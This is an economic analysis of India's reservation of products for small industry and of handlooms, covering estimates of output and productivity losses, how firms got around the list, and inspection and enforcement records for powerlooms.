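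The critic's case that reservation held back employment is strongest for the years after 2000, when most production licensing had ended and reservation was one of the main barriers left. In the 1970s, licensing could have kept large firms out of soap or bolts even without reservation, so ending reservation then might have created fewer jobs. There is no comparable evidence from those earlier decades.

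## What reservation cost in output, quality and productivity

Reservation affected far more people than factory workers, because it determined who made many everyday goods and affected their quality and price. Published estimates of India's gains from ending it range from a 0.29 percent rise in welfare to a 78 percent fall in a price index. On a common scale, they suggest that the policy cost India between 0.3 and 2 percent of output or consumption. That is a large loss for a rule covering about 4 percent of the economy, but it explains little of the productivity gap between Indian and American manufacturing.

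### How a limit on size wastes resources

Misallocation means that capital, workers or managers are in the wrong firms, so an economy produces less than it could with the same resources. Suppose another million rupees of machinery would raise one factory's output by 500,000 rupees a year, while a second factory would lose only 200,000 by giving that machinery up. Moving it would add 300,000 rupees a year to their combined output at no extra cost. Normally the first owner would borrow to buy the machinery, because it would more than pay for itself. Under reservation, that owner might already be at the investment ceiling and so be unable to buy it.

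The ceiling also wastes managerial talent. Some people can run a factory of 300 workers well, while others struggle with five. If the law stops the better managers from expanding, weaker ones meet the remaining demand from workshops that might otherwise have closed or never opened.

### A simulation of the ceiling

García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas (2014), in *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors*, simulate both effects with a span-of-control model, in which a manager's ability limits how large a firm can usefully grow. A firm's output y is

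y = z^(1−γ) × (k^ν × n^(1−ν))^γ

Here z is the manager's ability, k is capital and n is the number of workers. ν sets how much capital matters relative to labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much output rises when one manager takes on more of both. For India, the paper sets ν at 0.30 and γ at 0.58. Doubling a factory's workers and capital then raises its output by only about 50 percent, because the same manager has to oversee twice as much.

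The law enters the model as a maximum value of k in one part of manufacturing. Take an invented manager who, without the law, would choose 40 million rupees of machinery and 300 workers. Machinery costs 20 percent of its price each year in interest and wear. The manager must now keep to 10 million rupees, the ceiling in 2001, while wages and prices stay the same. The formula gives these results:

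| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery (million rupees) | 40 | 10 |
| Workers | 300 | 200 |
| Output, net of materials (million rupees a year) | 46.0 | 30.6 |
| Manager's profit (million rupees a year) | 19.3 | 16.2 |
| Extra output from one more million of machinery (million rupees a year) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The factory loses three-quarters of its machinery and a third of its workers. With fewer machines, each additional worker adds less output, so the manager stops hiring sooner.

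The country loses less than the missing 15 million rupees, because the other 100 workers and 30 million rupees of capital can produce something elsewhere. If they earn as much there as they would have in this factory, the net loss equals the fall in the manager's profit, about 3 million rupees a year, or roughly 7 percent of what the factory would have produced.

In the full model, the law also raises the price of reserved goods by 14 percent relative to other manufactured goods. At that price the manager would earn 20.7 million rupees from the small factory, compared with 19.3 million from making an unreserved product at full size, and so would stay small. A manager whose ideal factory had more than about 54 million rupees of machinery would earn more by switching to unreserved products. The most able managers therefore leave reserved goods to others, while the high price attracts people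 who would otherwise have worked for someone else.

#### Fitting the model to India

García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas fitted the model to 2001, before most products came off the list. They combined a survey of registered factories with one of unorganised workshops, and found that the average manufacturing plant had 2.6 workers and 42 percent of plants had nobody but the owner. The 100 most important reserved goods accounted for 13.1 percent of manufacturing jobs, so they gave the model's reserved sector about that share. They chose the model's ceiling so that plants below it held about the same share of manufacturing capital as in the data, 4.6 percent.

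Differences in ability alone could not produce so many tiny firms, so the model also gives each person an individual tax or subsidy on profits. Less able people tend to receive the subsidies, which could represent India's other support for small firms, or the lack of nearby factories that leads villagers to open workshops. The subsidies stay in place when the ceiling is removed, so the simulation isolates the effect of reservation.

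The table shows how the economy changes in the long run when the ceiling goes.

| | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, reserved goods | 123 |
| Output per worker, other manufacturing | −9.7 |
| Output per worker, all manufacturing | 6.8 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity, manufacturing | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity, whole economy | 0.75 |
| Consumption | 1.3 |
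| Investment | 4.1 |

Output per worker more than doubles in reserved goods, partly because able managers return to making them. Other manufacturing loses those managers, so its output per worker falls. The number of people running manufacturing firms drops by 12 percent, and the average plant grows from 2.65 workers to 2.90.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital together. Extra capital accounts for 71 percent of the gain in output per worker in manufacturing and 62 percent in the whole economy, so TFP rises much less than output per worker. Manufactured goods make up 71 percent of the value of investment goods but only 13 percent of the value of consumer goods. Reservation made manufactured goods more expensive, which raised the price of new machinery and left the whole economy with less of it.

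#### How far to trust the simulation

The results hardly depend on how easily customers can replace reserved goods with others. If customers switch more readily, the gain for the whole economy is 2.03 percent instead of 1.97. Easier switching would by itself reduce the loss, since customers could avoid the expensive goods. But the fitted model also gives reserved goods more weight, because people who still bought them when they could easily have switched must have valued them more.

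The height of the ceiling matters far more. With a ceiling of 120 million rupees, about 12 times higher, reservation would have caused no loss in the model. Managers with smaller factories could then have supplied all the reserved goods the country wanted, and the ablest managers could have made other goods. A size limit covering a small enough part of industry would be harmless for the same reason.

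The model leaves out the large factories that kept making reserved goods under Carry On Business licences, and those that could expand by exporting. It therefore probably underestimates the size of the producers of reserved goods, and so overestimates the loss. It also ignores the quality of the goods, which would lead it to underestimate the loss.

Reservation was only one source of misallocation in India. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas cite an estimate by Hsieh and Klenow that Indian TFP would rise by around 50 percent if capital and labour moved to where they were most productive. A 2 percent gain in manufacturing TFP from ending reservation is small by comparison.

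### What happened to output and productivity after the reform

Early studies of the reform gave mixed results. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas report that Bollard, Klenow and Sharma found no significant rise in productivity at plants making reserved goods. They also cite early work by Tewari and Wilde, who found that some firms gave up formerly reserved goods while firms from other product lines began making them. Both results can fit the model, because much of the gain it predicts comes from changes in which firms make a product. A study of whether each plant improved would not measure that gain.

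Balasundharam (2018), in *Bottlenecks versus ripple effects*, estimates the effects of dereservation using difference-in-differences on registered factories from 2000 to 2012. After a product was dereserved, the quantity produced rose by 32 percent and revenue by 24 percent, which implies that prices fell by about 8 percent. Productivity in the reserved markets rose by 18 percent. Production moving to more productive factories accounted for 82 percent of this gain, and improvements within individual factories accounted for the rest. Among incumbents, a factory that had been 10 percent more productive than another gained an extra 0.8 percent in market share.

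Balasundharam estimates the productivity gain for manufacturing as a whole at 2.3 percent, before counting any effect on suppliers and customers. This is close to the simulation's 2 percent. The agreement is encouraging because the simulation uses a theory fitted to 2001, while Balasundharam's estimate is based on what factories did afterwards.

*Management practices, competition, and multi-product firms in developing countries* (Gimenez-Perales and Mulyukova, 2025) estimates that entrants increased their output by about 23 percent and their number of products by 12 percent. Incumbents cut their product lines by about 3 percent, with no clear change in output on average. But output rose by about a third among the best-managed fifth of incumbents and fell by about a third among the worst-managed fifth.

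The gap between well-managed and badly managed factories may partly result from how Gimenez-Perales and Mulyukova measure management. They rank factories by the output left unexplained after accounting for productivity, spending on know-how and the number of products. A factory that grew after dereservation could therefore rank as well managed because it grew. A separate check, using management scores from interviews matched to factories by industry and size, also suggests that better-managed incumbents coped better.

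### Quality, variety and price

Official surveys record how many biscuits a factory sells and at what price, but not their quality. Pahurkar and Soundararajan infer quality from sales. If two factories charge the same price and one sells far more, the method treats its biscuits as better.

To do this, they need to know how strongly price affects sales. Comparing prices with sales directly would mislead, because good products often cost more and sell well anyway. So they use differences in what factories paid for electricity. Expensive electricity raises a factory's prices but should not change what customers think of its biscuits.

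By this measure, quality rose by about a third after dereservation, though the margin of error is wide. The gains were concentrated in factories above the investment ceiling or within 5 million rupees of it. Smaller factories showed no clear improvement.

Average prices did not fall, but buyers got better goods for their money. Pahurkar and Soundararajan estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 17 percent, or by 13 percent in a version of the test where the result was not statistically significant. The number of factories making a product rose by about 12 percent, which gave buyers more choice.

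The effect on a product depended on how much its quality could vary. Where quality varied little between factories, prices fell by about 18 percent in one version of the estimate, and quality did not improve. Where it varied a lot, quality rose and prices did not fall. The lower prices for fairly uniform goods may help reconcile these results with the 8 percent fall in prices that Balasundharam found. The studies may also disagree because they cover different years and samples.

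#### The 78 percent fall in the price index

Pahurkar and Soundararajan also calculate how far prices in 1998 to 2000 would have had to fall to make buyers as well off as they were with the goods on sale from 2007 to 2009. For products that left the reserved list, the required fall is 78.3 percent. Better quality and new varieties each account for roughly 60 percent of the gain, and higher prices offset 19 percent of it. For products the government never reserved, the figure is 27.6 percent, presumably because technology and much else improved everywhere. Pahurkar and Soundararajan attribute the difference of 50.7 percentage points to dereservation.

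The direction of the change is believable, but its size depends heavily on one number. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between versions of a product when prices change. If new versions take up a share s of spending, the index counts them as equivalent to multiplying all prices by

(1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

Suppose new versions take 35 percent of spending on a product. If σ is 1.46, the average that Pahurkar and Soundararajan estimate across industries, buyers gain as much as from a 61 percent price cut. If σ is 3, the gain equals a 19 percent cut. The gain is larger when σ is low because buyers then see each version as hard to replace.

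The calculation also treats each factory's version of a product as a separate variety. That makes sense for biscuits, but a builder may not care which of two factories made a bolt. The estimated rise in quality depends on σ as well. When Pahurkar and Soundararajan use a σ of 3.7 from research on imports, the rise shrinks to about 12 percent and could be due to chance. They prefer their own estimates because import data may not describe Indian buyers.

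### Costs outside the reserved list

Reservation also raised costs for industries that were never on the list. According to Balasundharam, other factories used about half of the reserved products as inputs. Unless it could import bolts, an Indian machine builder had to buy them from workshops that could not grow or from the few large factories still allowed to make them.

Boehm, Dhingra and Morrow (2022), in *The Comparative Advantage of Firms*, found that factories paid about 8 to 12 percent less for an input after dereservation. Better access to inputs also changed what factories made. When the government opened cotton products to firms of any size, for example, a maker of cotton clothes became more likely than a maker of silk clothes to start producing cotton textiles. A factory that knows how to work with cotton can use that knowledge to make a second product, but only if it can get cotton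 inputs on good terms.

Boehm and colleagues compared how much reserved inputs and import tariffs on inputs discouraged this kind of expansion, and estimated that reservation had the same effect as a 9.5 percent tariff. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas put India's average tariff on intermediate goods at about 20 percent in 2002. The 9.5 percent estimate relies on a model of how factories choose their products, and it measures reservation's effect on that choice, not how much output the country lost.

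Reservation reduced sales for suppliers to the reserved industries, because small factories bought fewer materials than large ones would have. Balasundharam finds that productivity among suppliers rose by about 5 percent after dereservation. Suppliers that had depended more on reserved industries gained more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that dependence was associated with 6 percent more sales, partly through higher prices.

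Firms paid about 9 percent less for inputs that had come off the reservation list, but average productivity in their industries fell by 0.5 percent. In markets with few competitors, the most productive firms kept some of the savings as higher profit margins instead of cutting prices and selling more, so less productive firms made a larger share of the output.

The gain in manufacturing productivity from ending reservation grows from 2.3 percent to 3.7 percent if the reserved industries' suppliers and customers face enough competition. More than a third of the larger gain comes from these linked industries. The extra gain disappears if the linked markets are highly concentrated. A government that lifts restrictions on one sector may therefore see little benefit beyond that sector if a few firms dominate the linked industries.

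In the simulation by García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, reservation also lowered output per worker in agriculture and services. Removing the ceiling makes machinery cheaper, so these industries use 1.1 percent more capital per worker and produce 0.3 percent more output per worker. The effect is small, but agriculture and services made up nearly three-quarters of the economy.

### Why the figures range so widely

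The five studies measure different things, and two of their headline figures are simulations.

| Study | Headline figure | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas | Output per worker up 2% | Simulation | Whole economy in the long run |
| Gimenez-Perales and Mulyukova | Welfare up 0.29% | Simulation | India, if dereservation only brings in more firms |
| Balasundharam | Productivity up 2.3%, or 3.7% with linked industries | Estimate from the reform | Manufacturing |
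| Boehm and colleagues | Reservation equal to a 9.5% tariff | Estimate using a model | Factories that bought reserved inputs |
| Pahurkar and Soundararajan | Price index down 78.3% | Calculation from estimated quality and σ | Products that left the list |

Much of the spread comes from what each study covers. In a single simulation by García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, output per worker rises by 123 percent for reserved goods, 6.8 percent for manufacturing and 2 percent for the whole economy. The price index covers only goods that left the list, so its fall should be compared with the 123 percent. If households spent 3.7 percent of their money on reserved goods, which is those goods' share of the economy in the simulation, a 50.7 percent fall in their price would save households about 2 percent of their spending. This conversion is rough and subject to all the doubts about σ, but it brings the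 largest figure into line with the others.

The 0.29 percent figure is low partly because Gimenez-Perales and Mulyukova leave out the investment ceiling. Their model treats dereservation as the arrival of more firms in a sector, which lowers prices and leads firms to drop their weakest products and concentrate on their best. No law in the model holds capable managers back, so ending reservation can't free them. The model also leaves out wages and the extra machinery that produces most of the gain in García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas's simulation.

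Gimenez-Perales and Mulyukova designed their simulation mainly to show how much management matters. In it, ending reservation would raise welfare by 0.39 percent in a country managed as well as the United States. Raising Indian management to the American level would increase welfare by 82 percent, which makes reservation look like a minor problem. But the 82 percent figure assumes India could improve its management at no cost, whereas the government could end reservation by issuing an order.

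The 0.29 percent is best compared with the 1.3 percent rise in consumption in the other simulation, because people's welfare depends on what they consume. Even 1.3 percent probably overstates the welfare gain, because it compares India with the ceiling to India long after the ceiling has gone and leaves out the years in between, when households would have to consume less to pay for the new machinery.

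## How firms got around the reserved list

Estimates of what reservation cost usually assume that firms obeyed it. For example, the simulation by García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas has no large producers of reserved goods. In practice, large firms found several ways to make, sell or replace these goods. Some were evasion, some were leakage, and some used exceptions that the government had allowed. Each probably reduced both the policy's cost to the country and the protection it gave small factories.

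### Splitting a business into several units

The simplest way to expand without crossing the investment ceiling was to open a second factory. The Expert Committee on Small Enterprises reported that makers of reserved products often "merely clone themselves", setting up parallel units instead of enlarging the first. For example, the bolt maker who could not add a press without crossing the ceiling could put it in a new unit in a brother's name. Both units would then count as small, although the family's combined machinery exceeded the limit.

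Officials had considered closing this gap. According to Tyabji, in 1972 four of the eleven members of a committee drafting a law on small industry wanted to add up the machinery in all the units that one nuclear family owned. These four included the chairman and two members connected with small firms. The majority, mostly civil servants and professionals, replied that nobody could monitor ownership in this way.

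Splitting a business between brothers was leakage if they really ran separate firms. If one owner secretly controlled both, it was evasion, at least after 1980, when the industry ministry said that a small unit was exempt from licensing only if no other undertaking owned and controlled it. Nobody knows how common either was. Tyabji noticed newspaper advertisements honouring the founders of groups of apparently small firms. He checked a few of the firms' names and found that some were registered as small units.

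An owner could stay under the investment ceiling by dividing a row of lathes between two buildings, but could not divide a single production line. In submissions to the Expert Committee, companies said the smallest workable plant would cost 70 million rupees for laminated paper cups and 30 to 120 million for modern sanitary towels, when the ceiling was 6 million. The companies had a reason to quote high figures because they wanted to make these products themselves, but even half the lowest figure would have been more than twice the ceiling.

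Some owners would have split their businesses even without a reserved list. In the mid-1990s a small firm paid no excise duty on its first 3 million rupees of sales, so two units selling 3 million each paid nothing, while one unit selling 6 million paid duty on half. Policy Edge's *The Multi-Plant Trap* reports that Indian companies run several mid-sized plants partly to stay below labour-law thresholds, and partly because small plots of land are easier to buy than one large site.

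### Large brands that bought from small makers

Reservation did not cover marketing, so a large firm could lawfully buy goods from small factories and sell them under its own name.

Ice cream was on the reserved list, and large organizations looked for ways around it. In 1996 the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that the National Dairy Development Board was selling ice cream through its Mother Dairy outlets in Delhi and had contracted out the manufacturing to small producers. The Development Commissioner for small industry had nevertheless ordered an inquiry in 1995 into the Board's investments at its Mother Dairy plant. The newspaper also reported that Unilever, which had recently bought the Kwality and Milkfood brand names, had "tried to bypass" the policy and was pressing the government to take ice cream off the list.

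In March 1994 a member of parliament asked in the Lok Sabha (1994), the lower house, whether the government had let multinationals and big industrial houses into ice cream while it was still reserved. The government took ice cream off the list on 3 April 1997. The following month a minister told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1997), that any company could now make it without an industrial licence. He was answering a question about reports that Nestlé had already set up more than 200 chilling centres, which his ministry said it knew nothing about.

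Small makers could gain from producing goods for large firms to brand and sell, because they kept the manufacturing work while the large firm found the customers. The Expert Committee wanted more of these arrangements. Since 1993-94, small factories had lost their excise exemption on goods they made under another company's brand, which gave large firms less reason to buy from them, and the Committee asked the government to restore it. But these arrangements left large firms with their advantage in marketing, one of the advantages officials had meant reservation to offset.

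A supplier with one big customer might be independent only on paper. By the early 1970s, government aid for small industry excluded any unit that was a subsidiary or associate of a larger company, got a sizeable part of its capital from larger firms, or borrowed on a big firm's guarantee. Tyabji concluded that officials mostly did not apply these tests.

Large firms also had a reason to hide their control of some suppliers. A small factory that made parts for a large firm could register as an ancillary, and from 1975 an ancillary could own 1.5 million rupees of machinery instead of the usual 1 million. But a registered ancillary could not be under its customer's control. Tyabji suggests that large firms evaded this rule by leaving their captive suppliers unregistered as ancillaries, so that officials saw only independent small units. This would explain why official statistics showed few ancillaries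 while many observers believed that large firms had plenty of them.

### Producing above the licensed cap

A Carry On Business licence let a large factory keep making a reserved product, up to its highest annual output in the three years before reservation. For example, a shoe factory that had made 70,000, 80,000 and 75,000 pairs in those years could go back to making 80,000, but making 90,000 would have been evasion.

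The Expert Committee says that some large factories produced more than their caps, but it does not give the number of cases or the amount of output. The large metal manufacturers that Guhathakurta studied, by contrast, increased their sales lawfully by using more of the capacity they already had.

This should have been the easiest breach for officials to detect. The licence named the factory and the quantity it could make, so they would only have had to compare it with the factory's production records.

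### Promising to export

Under the export exception, even a large new factory that kept its promise to export could sell a quarter of its goods in India, or half if it made garments.

A garment factory could own 30 million rupees of machinery, five times the ordinary ceiling in 1996, and did not have to meet the export share until its third year. But at least half of its exports had to go to countries outside the quota system that rich countries used to limit clothing imports from each supplier. The Expert Committee thought India sold poorly in those markets because its clothes could not compete there. A factory that exported only the required half of its output still had to sell a quarter of its output in them, so some firms probably promised exports they could not deliver.

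Firms allowed to make reserved goods on condition that they exported a share of them could evade the policy by exporting too little. If a factory made 100,000 shirts and had to export 50,000 but exported only 20,000, an extra 30,000 would end up on the home market. According to the Expert Committee, firms did miss their export obligations, and the extra output competed with that of small factories.

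### Imports

Reservation restricted who could make a product in India, but it did not apply to factories abroad. This made little difference while India kept most foreign goods out. After the trade reforms that began in 1991, imports became the main way around the policy.

The Expert Committee checked the 1,045 reserved products against the import rules of late 1996. Firms could freely import 563 of them, or 54 percent. Imports of 349, or 33 percent, were still restricted, and the rest came under special licences or a mixture of rules. The Committee remarked that the government let multinationals compete freely with small Indian firms but did not let large Indian companies do so.

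Some imports competed with large Indian firms whose own production the reserved list restricted. Kirloskar Brothers, a large pump maker, told the Expert Committee that it could not expand its production of small centrifugal pumps, while pumps from Italy, South Korea and Taiwan had entered the Indian market. Crushing the main oilseeds, such as groundnut and mustard, was also reserved for small mills. After the government opened up imports of edible oil in March 1995, a large Indian oil company complained that these imports were rising. It could not build a modern mill in India, but a foreign company with such a mill could sell its oil there.

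Tariffs still gave small factories some protection, and most consumer goods could not yet be imported freely. Garments, for instance, needed a special import licence. But the Expert Committee expected every reserved product to face imports at fairly low tariffs within five to ten years. It noted that toy industries had prospered elsewhere in Asia while India's had grown little, and blamed the exclusion of large companies for the weakness of several such industries. Indian toymakers would therefore have to compete with larger foreign factories after being prevented from growing large themselves.

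The Expert Committee considered this the strongest argument for abolishing the list immediately. Officials were still making a similar point in 2015, when the government removed the last 20 items on the advice of a committee that had cited the opening to imports, according to domain-b's *Govt ends product reservation for MSEs, de-reserves remaining 20 items*.

### Reserved items that small firms hardly made

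For many items there was little small-scale production to protect in the first place. The government's census of registered small units for 1987-88 covered 1,076 reserved items, counted at a detailed level. The Expert Committee reports what it found:

- 68 items accounted for 81 percent of the value of reserved production and 83 percent of the units making reserved products.
- For 692 items, all the small firms together made goods worth 100 million rupees or less.
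- For 90 items, there was only one maker each.
- No firm made 233 of the items.

Further inquiries found that small firms made many of the 233 missing items, but only in negligible quantities. The census also left out unregistered workshops, which may have made some of the items.

According to the same census, reserved items provided 28 percent of small industry's output. If 68 items made up 81 percent of that, they provided about 23 percent of the total, and the other thousand or so provided about 5 percent. Officials therefore had to enforce a long list of reservations, most of which protected little production.

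For an item that no small firm made, reservation only kept out new large factories. Customers had to buy imports, buy from large factories that already had licences, or do without. In some cases small firms may not have made the item because the necessary plant cost more than the ceiling allowed, as the paper-cup company argued.

Large manufacturers could also lawfully make close substitutes for reserved products that fell just outside the list's wording. Laminated paper cups were reserved, but composite containers were not, according to the same company. In 1996 a committee of officials recommended clearer or more up-to-date descriptions for 63 products.

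### Inspectors and penalties

Breaking the reservation rules was an offence under the 1951 industries Act, but the Expert Committee concluded that the government had not enforced them. The penalties were nominal and the responsible agencies did not monitor violations effectively. Some of the orders and press notes on the policy had no legal force. The industry ministry had an Encroachment Committee to check whether larger firms were moving into reserved products, but the committee had no powers.

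The Committee lists these failings but does not count prosecutions, raids or fines. The inquiry into the Mother Dairy plant shows that officials sometimes investigated. In May 1997 a member of the Rajya Sabha asked in parliament whether multinationals had entered the small-scale sector by "irregular and surreptitious means", and whether a small-industry association had asked the government to penalise them. The question is not evidence of how many firms broke the rules.

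Inspectors visited small factories often, but mainly to enforce labour, tax and environmental laws. According to the Expert Committee, paying inspectors to "look the other way" was often a major cost for small firms. In the metal workshops that Guhathakurta studied, owners paid when their production or labour conditions were below standard. An owner who could pay an inspector to ignore poor working conditions could presumably also pay one to ignore a machine that put the firm over the investment ceiling. The Committee blamed corruption on the lack of consequences for officials who misapplied the law. It suggested choosing factories for inspection by a public draw each month, so that no inspector could keep returning to the same owner.

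### Evidence that the ceiling still held firms back

The ceiling held some factories back, so firms could not all have got around the rules easily. Martin and colleagues found that after its removal, investment rose most in incumbents with 9 to 10 million rupees of machinery, just under the legal limit, and also rose in those just above. Investment did not rise among small incumbents generally, because those under the ceiling reduced their capital by about 2.5 percent on average.

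The ceiling may also have deterred new producers. Factories with less than 10 million rupees of machinery had always been free to make reserved products, yet those that started making a product only after it left the list raised their output by about 27 percent and their capital by about 8 percent. Martin and colleagues suggest that such factories had stayed away because they knew they could not grow past the ceiling, or because large licensed producers had dominated the market.

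The jump in investment might instead reflect owners merging their units. The factory survey treats nearly every plant as a separate business, so an owner who closed a second unit and moved its machines into the first would seem to have invested. But owners would have little reason to merge units if running them separately had no disadvantages, so this explanation also implies that the ceiling was a burden.

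A change in reporting is a less convincing explanation. Owners may have understated their machinery to stay under the ceiling and begun to report it honestly once their product left the list, but a factory still had to stay under the ceiling to qualify for other small-industry support. Employment in these factories also grew strongly, which a change in reporting would not explain. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2025) found gains in quality at factories close to the ceiling, which is further evidence against this explanation.

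Owners could split a business, but this was a poor substitute for enlarging a factory. It probably helped those who wanted a few more ordinary machines but did little for those who wanted one expensive production line.

### What officials could check

The ways round the list differed in what an official would have had to find out to stop them.

| Way round the list | Label | What an official would need to know |
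|---|---|---|
| Second unit in a relative's name | Leakage, or evasion if one owner secretly ran both | Who really controls each unit |
| Large brand buying from independent small makers | Leakage | Nothing, because it was lawful |
| Captive supplier that looks independent | Evasion | Who finances and directs the supplier |
| Output under a Carry On Business licence | Permitted exception up to the cap, evasion above it | The factory's yearly output |
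| New large factory that promises to export | Permitted exception, or evasion if it breaks the promise | The share of output it exports |
| Imports | Leakage | Nothing, because they were lawful |

An inspector could enforce the investment ceiling in a registered factory by checking the machines and their invoices. Owners had a reason to register because it brought credit and other support. Licence caps and export promises also applied to one named factory and set a quantity that officials could measure. The government could have enforced these with stronger penalties and regular audits, but it introduced neither.

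It was much harder to establish who controlled a business, because an inspector would have had to trace family ties, loans, guarantees and private contracts. Tyabji argues that this would often have cost more than any single case was worth, although the cases together cast doubt on the whole programme. Officials could therefore limit the size of a factory fairly well, but could not stop a large company from profiting from what small factories made.

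## Rules against a technique: handlooms and bank computers

India also limited particular machines, whatever the size of the firm that owned them. Parliament reserved certain kinds of cloth for handloom weavers, and in the 1980s and 1990s bank unions signed agreements that limited computers. Because both restricted a technique, they resemble most AI laws more closely than the investment ceiling does. Enforcing the handloom rule depends on inspectors checking machines in several hundred thousand workshops, whereas bank clerks could see for themselves whether their employer had installed a computer.

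### Cloth that only handlooms may weave

The government has reserved some types of cloth for handlooms since 1950, 17 years before it began reserving products for small industry. It first did so under its general powers over textiles and essential goods. Opponents challenged the orders in several courts and lost, but ministers wanted a separate law to prevent further lawsuits. Parliament passed one in 1985. India Code's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985) gives the text as amended up to June 2026.

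The Act counts any loom not worked by power as a handloom. An advisory committee recommends which articles to reserve, and must consider whether an article is woven on handlooms for mass consumption or by tradition, and how many jobs reserving it would create. Once the government publishes an order, anyone weaving the article on powerlooms has three months to stop. Reservation for small industry was gentler, since it let large factories continue with capped capacity. Under the Act, the government can still allow powerlooms to weave a reserved article for research, or for export if handlooms can't meet foreign demand.

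The statement of reasons attached to the bill attributed weavers' difficulties mostly to poor marketing, but also to handlooms' technical limits, which put them at a disadvantage against mills and powerlooms. Banning rival cloth protects weavers from cheaper competition but doesn't help them find buyers.

The list began with 22 articles. In July 1996 the government cut it to 11 on the committee's advice, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of sub-committee for the issue of amendment of definition of “Handloom”* (2013). It still had 11 in August 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026).

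A powerloom owner needs to know the definitions of the 11 articles, not just their names. The current definitions date from a 2008 order, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 19 in The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985). The table simplifies five of them.

| Article | Only handlooms may weave | Powerlooms may weave |
|---|---|---|
| Saree | Cotton or silk with up to 45 percent man-made fibre, if it has a solid border, tie-dyed yarn or a design in extra threads | Chiffon, crepe and georgette; any saree with more man-made fibre |
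| Dhoti (a man's wrapped garment) | Cloth with a patterned border or end-band wider than 14 mm | Cloth with narrower patterns |
| Lungi (a wrapped skirt) | Checks or stripes in coloured yarn, with at least 64 lengthwise threads per inch | Plain or coarser cloth |
| Bed sheets and covers | Woven designs that repeat within 200 lengthwise threads | Plain sheeting |
| Tweed | Pure wool in checks or stripes | Wool mixed with other fibres |

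A powerloom owner can therefore lawfully weave a dhoti with a 12 mm patterned border, but commits an offence if the border is 16 mm. The definitions leave plenty of ways around the rules. A mill barred from copying a silk saree can sell a mostly polyester one with the same design, and many customers may prefer it because it costs less.

The meaning of "handloom" was also disputed. A ministry sub-committee considered changing the definition but recommended keeping it in its "purest form", because the weaver uses no power while weaving. The ministry agreed, according to the trade publication Indian Apparel. Yet the government pays for electronic jacquards, which use digital controls to lift individual threads to form a pattern. PIB reports that weavers who received them produced 55 percent more a day. The ban therefore covers power that drives the loom, but the government supports other labour-saving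 equipment attached to it.

Critics thought the government sometimes read the Act too narrowly. When officials argued that a process called CADEU fell outside the Act, Down To Earth's *Inactive act* (2008) objected that no mechanised process should be free to duplicate a cloth once the government had reserved it.

### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Powerloom owners challenged the Act in a 1987 petition. In *PARVEJ AKTAR Vs UNION OF INDIA* (1993), the Supreme Court of India found no conflict between the Act and an existing order controlling cotton textiles. According to a summary by Tax Management India, the court reasoned that the order dealt with finished products, while the Act dealt with protecting and developing the handloom industry.

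The court also found the restrictions reasonable. Most weavers lived in rural areas and faced much more powerful competitors, and Article 43 of the Constitution directs the state to promote cottage industries. An earlier judgment had established that even a total prohibition could be reasonable.

The court dismissed the challenge on 5 February 1993. The following month, a member of parliament asked how the government would now enforce the rules strictly (Rajya Sabha, *Dismissal of Petition against reservation made to Handlooms*, 1993).

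Powerloom owners later went to court again over the advisory committee appointed in 2001. In a petition published by Indian Kanoon, they complained that the committee did not meet every year to review the list and that only one or two of its 29 members represented powerlooms.

### Inspecting the powerlooms

Authorised officers can enter and search a workshop and examine its books. They can seize the cloth and the powerloom, but must return them if nobody starts a prosecution within six months. The police can act without first asking a court. Since 16 June 2026, an offender has faced up to three months in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or both. The court normally also confiscates the cloth and the loom.

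State governments do much of the inspecting, with money from the central government. The Ministry of Textiles' annual report for 2023-24 lists three central enforcement offices, in Delhi, Chennai and Ahmedabad. It also gives targets for the number of looms to inspect, and figures for cases and convictions up to March 2024. Later figures come from Lok Sabha's *हथकरघा उद्योग* (2026), a minister's written answer on the handloom industry, and the 2012-13 figures come from an earlier answer in the Lok Sabha.

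| Year | Powerlooms inspected | Cases | Convictions | Looms inspected per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012-13 | 249,344 | 72 | not given | 3,463 |
| 2022-23 | 188,642 | 53 | 61 | 3,559 |
| 2023-24 | 384,860 | 98 | 52 | 3,927 |
| 2024-25 | 397,777 | 57 | not given | 6,979 |
| 2025-26 (part) | 205,282 | 34 | not given | 6,038 |

Convictions exceeded new cases in 2022-23, presumably because courts were finishing older ones. New cases were also few in earlier years. Lokmat Times reports 218 cases from about 1.1 million inspections over roughly four years to February 2022.

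The powerlooms that inspectors must check are spread across many small units. A 2013 survey counted 2.49 million looms in 385,596 units, according to Technical Textiles, or between six and seven per unit. If the number of looms has not changed much, inspectors checked about 16 percent of them in 2024-25. At that rate, the average loom would be inspected once in six years.

If a powerloom wove reserved cloth all year and every inspection led to a conviction, a 16 percent chance of inspection would make the expected fine 1,600 to 4,000 rupees a year, or roughly 4 to 11 rupees a day. Losing the loom or going to prison would hurt far more. But the real chance of conviction is probably much lower, because an inspector sees only what is on the loom that day and has to judge it against rules on thread counts and border widths.

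#### Obedience or poor detection?

One case in several thousand inspections could mean that nearly all owners obey, or that inspectors rarely catch those who don't. In 2024-25 officials inspected slightly more looms than the year before and lodged about 40 percent fewer cases. The drop may reflect better obedience, or hurried inspections by officials trying to meet a target.

Press reports suggest that few violations are detected. Telangana's handloom department recorded only 28 cases between 2004-05 and 2019-20, according to The Hans India's *Handloom Act violators go scot-free*. The newspaper thought cloth sold as handloom in the region's showrooms most likely came from powerlooms, because the substitution more than doubled the profit margin. Local officials evidently still see a risk of violations. The head of the administration in Namakkal, a district of Tamil Nadu, warned powerloom owners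 against making the reserved articles, according to Apparel Resources.

Evasion looks common enough to worry weavers, but its scale is unknown because complaints and warnings don't show how much reserved cloth powerlooms make. Testing samples from shops would be a better guide than counting prosecutions.

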